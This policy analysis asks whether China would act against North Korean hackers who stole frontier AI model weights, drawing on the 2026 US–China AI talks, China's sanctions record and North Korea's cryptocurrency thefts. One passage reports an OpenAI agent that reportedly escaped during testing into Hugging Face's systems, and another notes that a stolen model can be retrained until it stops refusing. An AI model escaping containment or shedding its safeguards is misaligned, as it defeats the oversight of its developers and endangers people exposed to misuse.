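# Would China act if North Korea stole a frontier AI model?

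## North Korea's hackers and the US–China talks on AI

North Korea runs one of the world's most active state hacking programmes. Its hackers spy on foreign governments, as other states' hackers do, but they also steal more money than any other government's hackers, mainly in cryptocurrency. Since May 2026 the United States and China have been discussing how to reduce the risks of the most capable AI systems. The US Treasury Secretary has described one aim of the talks as keeping such systems away from "non-state actors", meaning people or groups who do not act under any state's authority. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, would be an obvious target for North Korea. After such a theft, much would depend on China, which borders North Korea, accounts for most of its trade and has a defence treaty with it.

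Nobody has reported a theft of this kind. Any judgement about how China or Russia, North Korea's other main partner, would respond must therefore be inferred from related cases, such as the two countries' record on sanctions and on earlier North Korean cyberattacks.

### The hackers

Most of the known hacking units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, which the government formed in 2009 by merging several older army and ruling party bodies. North Korea denies hacking anyone and publishes nothing about the units. Their names come from security companies and foreign governments, which group intrusions by shared code, servers and working habits and label each group. Companies group the intrusions differently, so one unit may have half a dozen names, and a name may cover several units.

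Lazarus is the loosest of these labels and covers several state hacking groups. The US Treasury sanctioned Lazarus and two offshoots, Bluenoroff and Andariel, in September 2019 and said the Reconnaissance General Bureau controlled all three. TraderTraitor is a narrower label, which US agencies first used in 2022 for trading applications containing malware that North Korean hackers sent to employees of cryptocurrency firms. The FBI now uses it for the activity it blames for the thefts from the exchanges DMM Bitcoin in 2024 and Bybit in 2025. Kimsuky mostly spies, and its members pose as journalists or scholars and send officials and Korea specialists plausible requests for an interview or a comment. They use the correspondence to steal passwords and learn what foreign governments are thinking.

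Apart from its hackers, North Korea has IT workers, probably several thousand of them, who take remote technology jobs under false identities and send their pay to the state. Many live in China or Russia. They answer to a range of bodies, including the party department that oversees the arms industry, and most of them just do the programming they were hired to do. But their jobs give them passwords and access that a hacker would have to work to get, and some have copied their employers' code and demanded money to keep it private.

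North Korea is one of the few states that rob cryptocurrency exchanges or hire out programmers under other people's names, and it does so largely for money. In 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council banned most of its exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, but the government still needs foreign currency, not least for its missile and nuclear programmes. Hacking requires a modest number of trained people and little imported equipment, and cryptocurrency can be sent without a bank that might refuse the transfer. The UN's Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions until its mandate ended in 2024, reported that year that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion.

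### Model weights and why nobody can recall them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, which start out arbitrary. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of text, repeatedly predicting what comes next, measuring its error and adjusting each number slightly to reduce it. The finished numbers are called the model weights. They contain the results of almost all the computing and research the developer paid for. The software needed to run them is comparatively short and much of it is public, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

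A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. That is a large file, but it fits on an ordinary hard drive, so its size does not protect it from theft.

Leading US developers do not normally give customers the weights of their models. Customers send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, so the company can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards to block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5. Officials could turn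 access off and on again because the weights had stayed on machines that Anthropic controlled.

None of this works on a stolen copy. The thief can run it on other computers without the developer's filters and account checks, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft for some time. Stolen cryptocurrency, by contrast, has only one holder at a time. Investigators can follow it on a public ledger, and an exchange can sometimes freeze it. If a thief returned stolen weights, or deleted them in front of witnesses, that would not prove there were no other copies.

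Developers of open-weight models deliberately accept the same loss of control by publishing the weights for anyone to download. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all Chinese models are open-weight. North Korea can therefore obtain capable models without stealing anything, and a theft would matter to the extent that the stolen model was better than the free ones. A government that wanted to respond to a theft could act only against the people who took the weights, the computers running them and the routes by which they might spread further, because it could not get the weights back.

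### The talks of 2026

An earlier US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, this was because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion veered into politics and trade. They date the renewed interest in talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its latest model, Claude Mythos, could find previously unknown security flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic invited selected organisations, none of them Chinese, to use Mythos to strengthen their own systems, and turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

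President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. On 14 May Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI, in order, as Semafor quotes him, "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A Reuters report carried by TechCentral gave the purpose as keeping non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The difference matters for a theft because a criminal can exploit a model through a paid account, whereas getting hold of one suggests possession. Bessent's words are closer to describing stolen weights than anything either government has published since.

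It seems fairly clear that Bessent had criminal and terrorist organisations in mind. According to the same Reuters report, officials had raised alarms about such groups using Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest US banks to repair their software. North Korea's hackers also attack financial targets, but they do it for a government. Bessent also said that he did not think China would be discussing the matter if it were ahead in AI, and that the US would put its own best practices and values into the arrangement and "roll those out to the world". China is unlikely to describe the talks that way.

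Five days later, on 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. That phrase, which MacCarthy and Schonander quote, describes only a format, with no protocol and no group of people to be denied access. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, meaning theft by China. His Republican colleague James Lankford supported the talks.

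Model theft came up over the summer as a possible subject for the talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposed a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines around several dangers, including model theft and use by third parties or non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who cited the proposal in July, thought it was too ambitious for the next phase. They wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and the two sides to leave red lines until they had rebuilt a minimum of trust. The governments' announcements since then are closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's approach than to Triolo's.

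The next step came out of trade negotiations, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on economic consultations. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. So the channel runs through economic officials, but the US side also deals with North Korea, since Bessent's department administers the US sanctions on North Korean hackers.

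After the New York meeting, Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to begin discussing protocols so that the two sides could agree on the main AI risks. His examples were runaway AI agents and, again, non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* carries the interview in Chinese translation and also reports his description of the planned emergency line for AI safety incidents.

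Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. According to the Chinese account of his conversation with Trump on 24 September, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This is the nearest Chinese equivalent to Bessent's phrase, which named a kind of actor. Xi's wording describes conduct without specifying who might be guilty of it, so it could in principle cover a state, including North Korea or the United States. Trump had written a few hours earlier that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

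Both governments published the results of the visit, and the texts nearly match. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and the next exchange "in November 2026". Both texts provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that US negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. However, the White House did not define an incident in its fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,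 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

A theft of weights might well count as a reportable incident, but nothing published so far settles it, and the Chinese side seems to have had other events in mind. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the negotiations on what the November exchange should cover. They wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which events must be reported, how quickly, with what information and with what consequences for failing to report. Their examples are models that go out of control or escape. In those cases the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, and the developer's government would naturally give the warning. A theft by North Korea would have a culprit, so the government giving the warning would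 also be asking the other to do something about it.

Neither model theft nor North Korea appears in China's list of September outcomes, or in the passages on AI that Stan and Berkowitz report from the White House fact sheet. North Korea's absence is more significant, because the Chinese list does cover another country's weapons. It records that the two leaders agreed Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. It also records joint police work against drugs, with dozens of suspects arrested in the two countries. The governments could therefore publish agreements about a third state and about cooperation against criminals. But the omissions do not show that the leaders never discussed North Korea or model theft, since a list of agreed results leaves out whatever they discussed without agreeing, and the same document mentions talks on "major international and regional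 issues" without saying which.

The emphasis had moved by 10 November, when Bessent gave a speech in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports him saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and he described the incident channel as a direct way to alert each other. The article's account of the speech does not mention non-state actors.

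Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination "to guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence" and to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in an interview the next day, Bessent singled out an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, he called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using in attacks. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

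It is uncertain whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident line, and before the summit he expected the leaders' meeting to advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's report of the leaders' meeting nor Bessent's later account of it describes a separate session, and a Caixin column published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

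### China's treaty with North Korea

China's position differs from that of any other country the United States might ask for help. On 11 July 1961, Premier Zhou Enlai and the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung signed a Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance in Beijing. Its second article requires each country to give the other military and other assistance at once, by all means at its disposal, if another state attacks the other and puts it in a state of war. The treaty is still in force and is China's only mutual defence treaty.

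China's defense treaty with North Korea does not oblige it to protect thieves. The duty to assist applies to armed attack, and a foreign request to arrest hackers or shut down servers is not an armed attack. The third article is more of a problem, because in it each country promises not to take part in any action or measure directed against the other. That promise has not stopped China from voting for UN sanctions on North Korea, but North Korea could cite it if Chinese officials joined a US-led operation against its hackers.

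The United States has asked China to help keep powerful AI models away from dangerous actors, and North Korea, China's ally, is one of them. If North Korean hackers stole the weights of a frontier model, would China act against them?

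## Three answers: China would act, would not, or would act selectively

No published author seems to have asked what China would do if North Korea stole a model's weights, but people who write about related subjects imply three answers. Supporters of the AI talks between the United States and China believe the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from third parties, which suggests that China would act. Critics of the talks, and of China's record on sanctions, give reasons to expect that it would not. Scholars who have studied how China carries out UN sanctions say it enforces them only some of the time, and they would probably expect similarly selective action after a theft.

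### China would act

This answer relies on China's self-interest and requires little goodwill towards the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies that would have to conduct the talks, argues that neither government wants capabilities relevant to weapons proliferation to spread to third parties. It therefore suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's national cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025, also covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

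North Korea's hackers would probably use a frontier model for cyberattacks first, which could also hurt China. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation about the May summit, draws the lesson from Claude Mythos that more capable models make both countries more vulnerable. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software would expose Chinese banks and power stations as well as American ones. China may be less prepared than the United States because it has had no access to Mythos.

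Some Chinese experts also argue that the danger crosses borders. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the agent. The centre concludes that China and the United States should look for practical, mutually beneficial ways to cooperate. However, anyone could download the Z.ai model, so the incident is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

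*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, comes closest to the case of stolen weights. It argues that governments with very different political systems now worry about the same few catastrophic uses of AI, and it proposes a common definition of a critical incident that would include the unauthorised copying of weights. Companies would report such incidents within about 72 hours. California already requires developers to report thefts of weights. But these duties fall on the company that lost the model and would not oblige another country's police to look for the thief.

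China has reasons to distrust North Korea in particular. After an earlier round of UN sanctions, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that China was probably coming to see the danger in North Korea's advancing weapons technology. Kim Jong Un had ignored Chinese calls for restraint, and his provocations were likely to bring more American attention to the region. A large attack with a stolen model could also bring more American attention, and Kim might not consult China before ordering one. But the Council also saw good reason to doubt that China would sincerely carry out the sanctions it had just voted for.

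Most of the writers on AI have terrorists or malfunctioning systems in mind. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, for example, describes the risk that groups might use AI tools to engineer pathogens. Applying their argument to North Korea assumes that China would fear a powerful model in the hands of an allied government roughly as much as in the hands of terrorists. China has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for 20 years, which counts against that assumption. But North Korea has never used a nuclear weapon in war, whereas its hackers are constantly active and would presumably use a stolen model immediately.

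Even if China saw the danger, it might not want to work with the United States on it. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. She thinks this makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### China would not act

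Sceptics can point out that China already tolerates a worse danger than a stolen AI model, which is a nuclear-armed North Korea. According to testimony in *Hearing on China's Relations with North Korea*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, China would prefer North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons but can tolerate a nuclear-armed ally more easily than war or collapse. North Korea is a buffer between China and South Korea, where the United States stations 28,500 troops. The testimony also says that when Kim Jong Un executed his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, who was known for his ties to China, Chinese leaders became more worried about the North Korean government's survival and less willing to punish it.

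If China can live with North Korean nuclear weapons, it could presumably live with a stolen AI model, though this inference holds better for some measures than for others. China's fear of a North Korean collapse gives it a strong reason to refuse the largest measures, such as cutting off trade, which might endanger the government there. It has a much weaker reason to refuse ordinary police work, such as arresting a few hackers in a Chinese city, because that would not put the government at risk.

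The sanctions record suggests a broader unwillingness to act. Justin Hastings, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, wrote in *The End of North Korean Sanctions Enforcement…and What Comes Next* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2024) that enforcement had been declining since 2018 and that China and Russia had stopped enforcing sanctions. He expected North Korea to take more risks as a result. Aaron Arnold, a former member of the UN panel on North Korea, said in RUSI's *China supported sanctions on North Korea's nuclear program* (2023) that the links between China and sanctions evasion were so extensive that it was "very hard to say it's not intentional".

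Lee and Kim (2022), in *From a willing good cop to a reluctant bad cop*, attribute the failure of the UN's efforts more to the way the United States strategically built up its sanctions regimes than to Chinese non-compliance. If they are right, China's record on sanctions is weaker evidence that China would refuse to help after a theft, though it could still object to another request from the United States.

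China might also decline to accept that North Korea was responsible. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and on 31 October the FBI blamed North Korea. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *朝鲜是全球最大加密货币交易所遭黑客攻击的幕后黑手？* (2026), reports that a South Korean journalist asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the accusation two days later, and Mao said China was not aware of the situation. The Paper (2026), another Chinese outlet, reports that the journalist also asked about a North Korean missile test. Mao replied that China had seen the reports, and noted that North Korea had repeatedly stated its position on recent US, South Korean and Japanese military activity.

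China's state news agency, Xinhua, then reported North Korea's denial in *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official, called the accusation a grave political provocation. Xinhua wrote that North Korea "allegedly" supported the hackers and described none of the FBI's evidence. But Trump had also expressed some doubt, saying he would raise the theft with North Korea if it was responsible. China's initial reluctance to comment therefore does not prove that it would refuse to investigate a stolen model.

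Rivalry with the United States is another reason China might not act. Senator Blumenthal told Semafor that the two countries were competing more than cooperating and that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a US think tank that favours talks but not a signed agreement, points out that an AI research programme that keeps to an agreement looks the same as one that breaks it, so a government that cheats gains an advantage over one that complies. Similarly, if Chinese officials searched for stolen weights and reported finding nothing, the United States might not be able to tell how hard they had looked.

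China might even want the weights. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* notes that US authorities have accepted and amplified industry reports of Chinese developers stealing AI models. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic warned in May that Chinese laboratories could use large-scale distillation and other methods to narrow the American lead to a few months. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, reproduces some of the original's abilities, whereas stolen weights would provide the model itself.

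None of this shows that China would try to obtain a copy from North Korea. But if Chinese officials wanted the weights, they would have reason to find the thieves quickly and to keep quiet about it, so other governments might see no response.

### China would act selectively

Selective enforcement means that a government applies a rule only to some offenders or at some times, as politics requires. *From Paper to Practice* (Berger, 2016) predicted that China would selectively enforce the UN resolution that followed North Korea's fourth nuclear test. The resolution limited imports of North Korean coal but exempted purchases for undefined "livelihood" purposes, which allowed China to buy more or less coal as it chose. Berger thought China wanted the exemptions as a source of leverage and would vary its enforcement according to how North Korea behaved, "taking action only sporadically".

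Berger found that China had been largely unresponsive when other governments shared intelligence about violations in progress. She doubted that Western pressure would change this, and thought that only North Korea's own conduct might. If she is right, an American warning about stolen weights would matter less than whether North Korea had used the model in a way that harmed or embarrassed China.

Others had noticed the same pattern earlier. In *Getting China to Enforce Sanctions on North Korea*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun (2013) concluded that China had more incentive to enforce sanctions than before but that the old obstacles remained, and they expected "lukewarm" enforcement. Wan Mahadi, Tan and Govindasamy later studied the sanctions of Trump's first term and attributed gaps in enforcement partly to "selective compliance" by China and other regional powers.

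A 2012 Carnegie Endowment analysis found that China had halted significant exports to North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, but otherwise did the minimum on sanctions because it wanted to preserve something like the existing political order in the region. China was therefore stricter about weapons supplies than about the ordinary trade that sustained North Korea. Its response to a theft might depend on whether it saw the model as a weapon or as another way for North Korea to make money.

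The inconsistency may come from different officials pursuing different interests at different stages, rather than from a single plan. The Asan Forum's *China's Interests, Actors, and the Implementation of Sanctions against North Korea* lists seven Chinese interests, including a North Korea without nuclear weapons, a stable border and a reputation as a responsible power. At the UN, China votes for sanctions in public, then uses the confidential sanctions committee to resist naming people and companies close to the North Korean government. At home, the government did not publish a list of banned luxury goods, which let it decide that a ski lift was not a luxury. Officials in the border provinces have their own concerns, particularly trade and migration.

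China can also comply with the wording of a rule and achieve little. The Asan Forum describes how North Korea obtained lumber trucks from China and used them to carry missiles in a parade. China showed the UN panel a certificate in which the buyer had promised to transport lumber. Open Nuclear Network's *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime* adds that Chinese ministries rarely write binding rules to carry out Security Council resolutions and mostly use administrative documents, which have a simpler drafting process. Officials would probably have even more discretion over stolen weights, since the Security Council designed its sanctions mainly around goods, money and people.

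This research suggests that if North Korea stole a model, China would avoid accusing it but might warn it in private. If the case became embarrassing enough, police might also arrest Chinese citizens who had rented servers to the hackers or moved money for them. These are inferences, because none of these scholars discusses AI. Open economic punishment seems less likely. In *Sanctions with Chinese Characteristics*, Poh (2021) found that China had been relatively restrained in using coercive economic measures up to March 2018, but the finding does not cover later years.

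The prediction that China would act selectively can fit almost any outcome unless it specifies in advance what would make China act. Secret enforcement is also hard to confirm. After the 2016 resolution, unnamed traders and bankers told reporters that China was checking more cargo and issuing directives to its banks, while China's foreign ministry denied that the country was turning away all North Korean ships. Selective enforcement works better for coal than for model weights. China can reduce coal purchases one month and increase them the next, but if it waited to act on a theft until North Korea had embarrassed it, the model might already have spread.

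### How much the talks could carry

Supporters of the talks disagree about whether the talks could make China more likely to act. Paul Triolo wants red lines that cover model theft, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too ambitious for now. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" discussions, in which each country explains how it handles a risk and then acts for its own reasons rather than in return for a concession.

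MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country's restraint depended on the other's. They would perhaps add a commitment to contact each other about urgent events outside scheduled meetings. Under their approach, the United States could tell China about a theft, but China would have made no promise about what to do next. Triolo's red lines would at least establish beforehand that both governments considered theft unacceptable, though the governments would still need to agree on who should respond and how.

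The two governments would struggle to agree on a red line for theft in any case. American officials already accuse Chinese developers of stealing models, so China might suspect the rule targeted its own companies. Triolo himself acknowledges that competition could damage the talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes his complaint that an Anthropic memo did not explain how deeper safety cooperation could survive "sharper competitive denial", meaning tighter restrictions on Chinese access to technology.

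One Chinese scholar, cited in AI Safety in China, supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept a passive role in rules that the United States had defined alone. An offer to help each other after any theft might meet that objection, but it would benefit China less than the United States, because Chinese developers publish the weights of nearly all their models.

An agreement would also need officials with the power to carry it out. The Asia Society study warns that China's formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. The commerce and foreign ministries can take part in talks, but they cannot direct the security services or the Ministry of Public Security, which enforces cybercrime law. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the planned incident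 channel do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A warning could therefore reach someone without the authority to order a search.

Past arrangements between the US and China have a mixed record. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. It also describes a 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets through hacking as short-lived and unenforceable. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* is more optimistic. It cites the two militaries' long-running agreement to discuss safety at sea, and argues that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

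A modest dialogue could be useful even if it never led to an arrest. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, argues that talking helps the United States see where Chinese AI is going. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers exchanges on testing for dangerous capabilities "delicate but doable". They are delicate because learning to test for a capability can come close to learning how to build it. A search for stolen weights would raise a similar problem, since Chinese investigators would need a way to recognise the model and American officials would be reluctant to tell them much about it.

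### Where the answers part

The disagreement comes down to several points:

- **Danger to China.** Would Chinese leaders see the stolen model as a threat to their own country, or mainly as an American problem?
- **North Korea's status.** Would they treat an allied government's hackers as they would treat terrorists or criminals?
- **Evidence.** Would they accept an American finding that North Korea was responsible, or insist on their own?
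- **Stability.** Could they put enough pressure on North Korea to matter without fearing its collapse?
- **Value of the weights.** Would they want the model contained, or want a copy?
- **Past enforcement.** Does China's sanctions record reflect a deliberate choice, weak control over local officials and companies, or objections to American policy?
- **The talks.** Would the incident channel reach people who could act, and would they want to?

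The table lists what we would expect to see under each answer. These predictions are inferences from the arguments above, and none of the people named here has made them. The first day would probably reveal little, because China could publicly claim ignorance, as it did over Binance, whatever it intended to do. Whether arrests followed would be better evidence, although a private warning to North Korea might never become known.

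| | First day | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China would act** | Says little in public, but takes the warning seriously and asks for evidence | Searches for hackers and servers in China, and presses North Korea privately | Arrests or expels those involved, and agrees with the United States on how to handle another theft |
| **China would not act** | Says it is not aware of the situation | Repeats North Korea's denial and turns down requests for help; may seek a copy | Makes no arrests and continues trade as before |
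| **China would act selectively** | Says it is not aware of the situation | Warns North Korea privately, but does little else unless the model harms China or the case exposes Chinese helpers | Prosecutes a few of its own citizens without blaming North Korea, then relaxes enforcement as attention fades |

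## Could North Korea steal a frontier model? Its thefts and its fake IT workers

North Korea's hackers have broken into large companies and reached their most closely guarded systems, and its IT workers have found jobs at hundreds of others. They could plausibly get into an AI laboratory's network too. It is much less certain that they could copy terabytes of weights before anyone stopped them, since robbing a cryptocurrency exchange involves moving hardly any data.

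### The exchange thefts

North Korea stole more cryptocurrency in 2026 than in any earlier year, and took most of it in one evening. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated North Korea's thefts at about $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company now attributes more than $13 billion in losses between 2021 and 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million over that period, and North Korea accounts for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026.

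A few large thefts dominate these totals. Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, lost between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion in February 2025, about 70% of that year's total. Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for both thefts, and The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026) notes that TRM Labs, another tracing company, had already reached the same conclusion about Binance. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that North Korea took roughly as much from Binance that evening as it had stolen in the previous six years combined. A record total may therefore result from just one more successful attempt.

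In April 2026, North Korean hackers stole nearly $300 million from KelpDAO and about $290 million from Drift, two platforms that use software instead of a bank to carry out trades and loans. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the KelpDAO theft. The Drift operation involved fake companies, and TRM Labs described recent attacks in which hackers spent weeks manipulating particular people and sometimes met them in person. In October, the exchange Bitget said North Korean hackers had stolen more than $387 million from it.

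Recent attacks have been so complex and precise that some security experts believe AI is helping the hackers research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Nobody has confirmed this, as Constantin (2026) points out in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. Skilled people with enough time could have planned the same attacks without AI.

### Five months inside Binance

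Binance's incident report of 3 November gives a fairly full account of how the hackers got in. It describes a campaign that began in June and compromised several employees' computers. Early reports, including Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, had traced the theft to one software engineer's laptop.

The first victim was an engineer on the team that looked after Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. He used a search engine to find a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a version containing malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then the hackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

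They next approached an engineer who was looking for a new job. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company wrote to the engineer on a recruitment platform in September. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test containing malware that Binance's security software missed.

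On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the company's wallet-signing service. A cryptocurrency transfer is valid if it carries a signature made with the wallet's secret key, and a signing service produces those signatures for an exchange. The hackers therefore only had to make Binance's own system approve their transfers, without taking anything out of the company.

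TRM Labs found that the hackers tested their code on another wallet about four hours before the main theft. They began the main theft by emptying five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, alerted Binance. But the hackers took $1.4 billion in bitcoin while staff were investigating, and about 50 further transactions followed. Binance lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the hackers' access while the attack was under way. It and other platforms froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

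Binance also said that it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. The hackers evidently fail most of the time, but they lose little by failing. If 57 independent attempts each had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about two in three. In practice the attempts are not independent, because the hackers learn from them, as they did from the engineer whose computer Binance replaced in June.

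An AI laboratory has similar weaknesses. Its engineers download coding tools and hear from recruiters, and many may well be considering another job. The Binance theft is therefore good evidence that North Korean hackers could get into an engineer's computer at a laboratory and move from there to other machines. It is weaker evidence that they could steal the weights, because a laboratory may keep those on systems that engineers' computers can't read directly.

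### How a fake IT worker gets a job

The IT workers also begin with a deception, but they want to stay employed. A worker first needs an identity, often stolen from a living or dead American. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) describes how workers forge Social Security cards and utility bills to support it. Many of their fake identity photographs apparently show the same tablecloth in the background.

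The worker then looks for a remote job in software development or technical support through a staffing agency or sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork, using AI tools to write the CV and track applications. ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* reports that one group of workers, which the security company Recorded Future calls PurpleDelta, used at least 22 fake identities and sent up to 60 applications a day. At that rate, an employer that rejects almost every fake applicant may still hire one.

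In June 2026 the investigations company Nisos said it had infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in job interviews (Mascellino, 2026, *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*). Sometimes a different person does the interview. Bojan Simic, who runs Hypr, an identity-verification company that sells protection against this kind of fraud, told Fortune (2025) that he had hired an engineer who interviewed very well, but someone else turned up on the first day. The impostor was not necessarily North Korean.

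After making an offer, the employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. The Week's *North Korea's army of fake IT workers* explains that the address often belongs to an American accomplice. The accomplice keeps the laptop switched on, usually alongside many others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls it from abroad, so the employer sees logins from the United States. The salary goes to an account that the worker or an accomplice controls, and most of it eventually reaches the North Korean state.

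Christina Chapman ran one of these farms from her home in Arizona. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes a video in which she complained that her clients were "going crazy". Behind her, metal racks held at least a dozen open laptops covered in sticky notes. Federal investigators raided the house a few months later. Prosecutors said her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

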